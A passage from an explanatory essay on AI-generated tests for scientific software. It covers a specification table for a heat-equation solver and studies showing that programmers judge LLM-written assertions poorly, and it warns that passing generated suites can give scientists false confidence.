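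| Units | Metres, seconds and degrees Celsius, with D in m²/s | The same run in millimetres gives the same temperatures |
| Valid inputs | D ≥ 0, dx > 0, dt > 0 and D dt/dx² ≤ 0.5 | A run with D = −0.0001 stops with an error |
| Conserved quantity | The sum of all the temperatures | The sum is the same after 100 steps, apart from rounding |
| Convergence | With r fixed at 0.25, halving dx cuts the error to a quarter | The observed order is between 1.9 and 2.1 |
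| Limiting cases | With D = 0 nothing changes, and after a long time every cell reaches the average | With r = 0.25, [0, 0, 1, 0, 0] becomes 0.2 in every cell after 100 steps |

Changing the units is enough to expose the missing exponent. In a run with dx = 0.05 metres and dt = 6.25 seconds, r should be 0.25. In millimetres, dx is 50 and D is 100, and r should still be 0.25. Without the exponent, r is 0.0125 in metres and 12.5 in millimetres, so the millimetre run stops with an error.

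This test would miss a solver that uses 2D in place of D, because a factor of 2 has no units. The sine wave would reveal that mistake, since its height would fall to about 0.02. With the stated error limit, the correct solver on 20 cells gives 0.1378 and passes, while the solver that stops one step early gives 0.1412 and fails. With a limit of 0.003, both would pass.

The test for valid inputs fails even on the correct `heat.py`, because `run` doesn't check the sign of D. This test comes from the specification, and no test based on the code's current behaviour would reveal the missing check. A generator that keeps only passing tests would discard it, so generators should show the scientist any failing test that comes directly from the specification.

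A specification like this is harder to write for exploratory work. Kanewala and Bieman found that scientists often don't know the requirements at the start, and that the limits of an input's valid range are hard to state in advance. But scientists usually know the units and a limiting case or two before they write any code, and can add the other entries later. A scientist may also write a mistaken belief into the specification, a risk with any expected result that comes from a description. But a colleague can check its seven lines much faster than a whole program.

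O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI tools should supply a check with any mathematical code they write, such as a comparison with a known quantity, a limiting case or another implementation. The scientist would then only have to confirm or correct the check.

### Reviewing generated tests

Someone still has to decide whether the generated tests are right, and reviewers have little time. Malik, Carver and Eisty (2025) surveyed 61 research software engineers for *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development*. They found that 84 per cent spent at most five hours a week reviewing other people's code. Respondents named finding the time as a barrier more often than any other. About 71 per cent said a typical review covered no more than 100 lines.

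Generated suites can easily exceed this. In Pasternak and colleagues' study, Claude Code's suites covered 93 per cent of lines on average, with one test for every 2.2 lines covered. At those rates, a 1,000-line program would have about 420 tests. At 105 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 12 hours, which is more than two weeks of a typical engineer's reviewing time.

People took roughly 105 seconds to judge a correct assertion in an experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. The 86 participants, about two-thirds of them professional developers, each saw ten short Python functions with their documentation. Each function came with an assertion about its output, written by a language model, and participants had to decide whether the assertion was true for every correct output.

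Participants recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither programming experience nor experience of writing assertions made a measurable difference.

The hardest example concerned a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10 per cent of the people who saw the assertion noticed that it was wrong. Running the function once on these two lists would have exposed the mistake.

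Review at this level of accuracy doesn't improve a test suite much. Suppose a generator writes 100 assertions and 10 are wrong. A reviewer with the average success rates would accept about 67 of the 90 correct ones and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The share of wrong assertions would fall only from 10 to 7 per cent, and the reviewer would have rejected 23 correct ones.

Plain-English explanations did not help participants overall. Participants did worse when an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions than when it was exact, yet they were more confident with these incomplete explanations than with none.

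Assertions that checked an arithmetic equality or the type of a value were among the easier ones to judge. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. They did better when they could compare an assertion with the documentation one condition at a time. Kaufman and colleagues used short, general-purpose functions and assertions from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the percentages may not apply to scientific code.

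The result does suggest that a generator presenting tests to a scientist could put the physical relations first, name the entry behind each one, and show an example with actual numbers. A physicist can check "The sum of the temperatures stays the same" against one line of the specification in seconds, but has to repeat the calculation to check `assert result == [0, 0.125, 0.75, 0.125, 0]`. Given hundreds of such assertions, most people would probably accept them without checking. The reviewer should still see the code, because an assertion can be wrong even when the sentence describing it is correct.

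### Cheap tests and unearned confidence

Generated tests could be very useful to projects that have none. Many scientists have neither the training nor the time to write a suite, and a generator can write one in minutes. Even tests that only record current behaviour would reveal when a new library or a colleague's edit changes the results. Some of Eisty and colleagues' respondents already write a test after they fix a bug, and a generator could write that test for them, as in the trial by Vathana and colleagues.

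Scientists may wrongly treat a passing test suite as proof that their results are right. More than half of the accounts in the 2026 study mentioned running the code as a check, and passing tests look like much stronger evidence. But if the generator took its expected results from faulty code, the tests may be the "misguided" kind that Zhao and colleagues counted, which pass because the code is wrong. A scientist who doubted a surprising result might then stop looking for the fault. Chu and colleagues therefore call for independent validation of what generated tests assert, along with supervision by people or other tools.

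None of these studies measured whether generated tests change how many wrong results scientists publish. The surveys of AI use also date from the summer of 2025, when most respondents used ChatGPT and few used agents. Agents now write and run tests on their own, so scientists will increasingly have to judge tests they did not design. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment found this difficult even for functions a few lines long.
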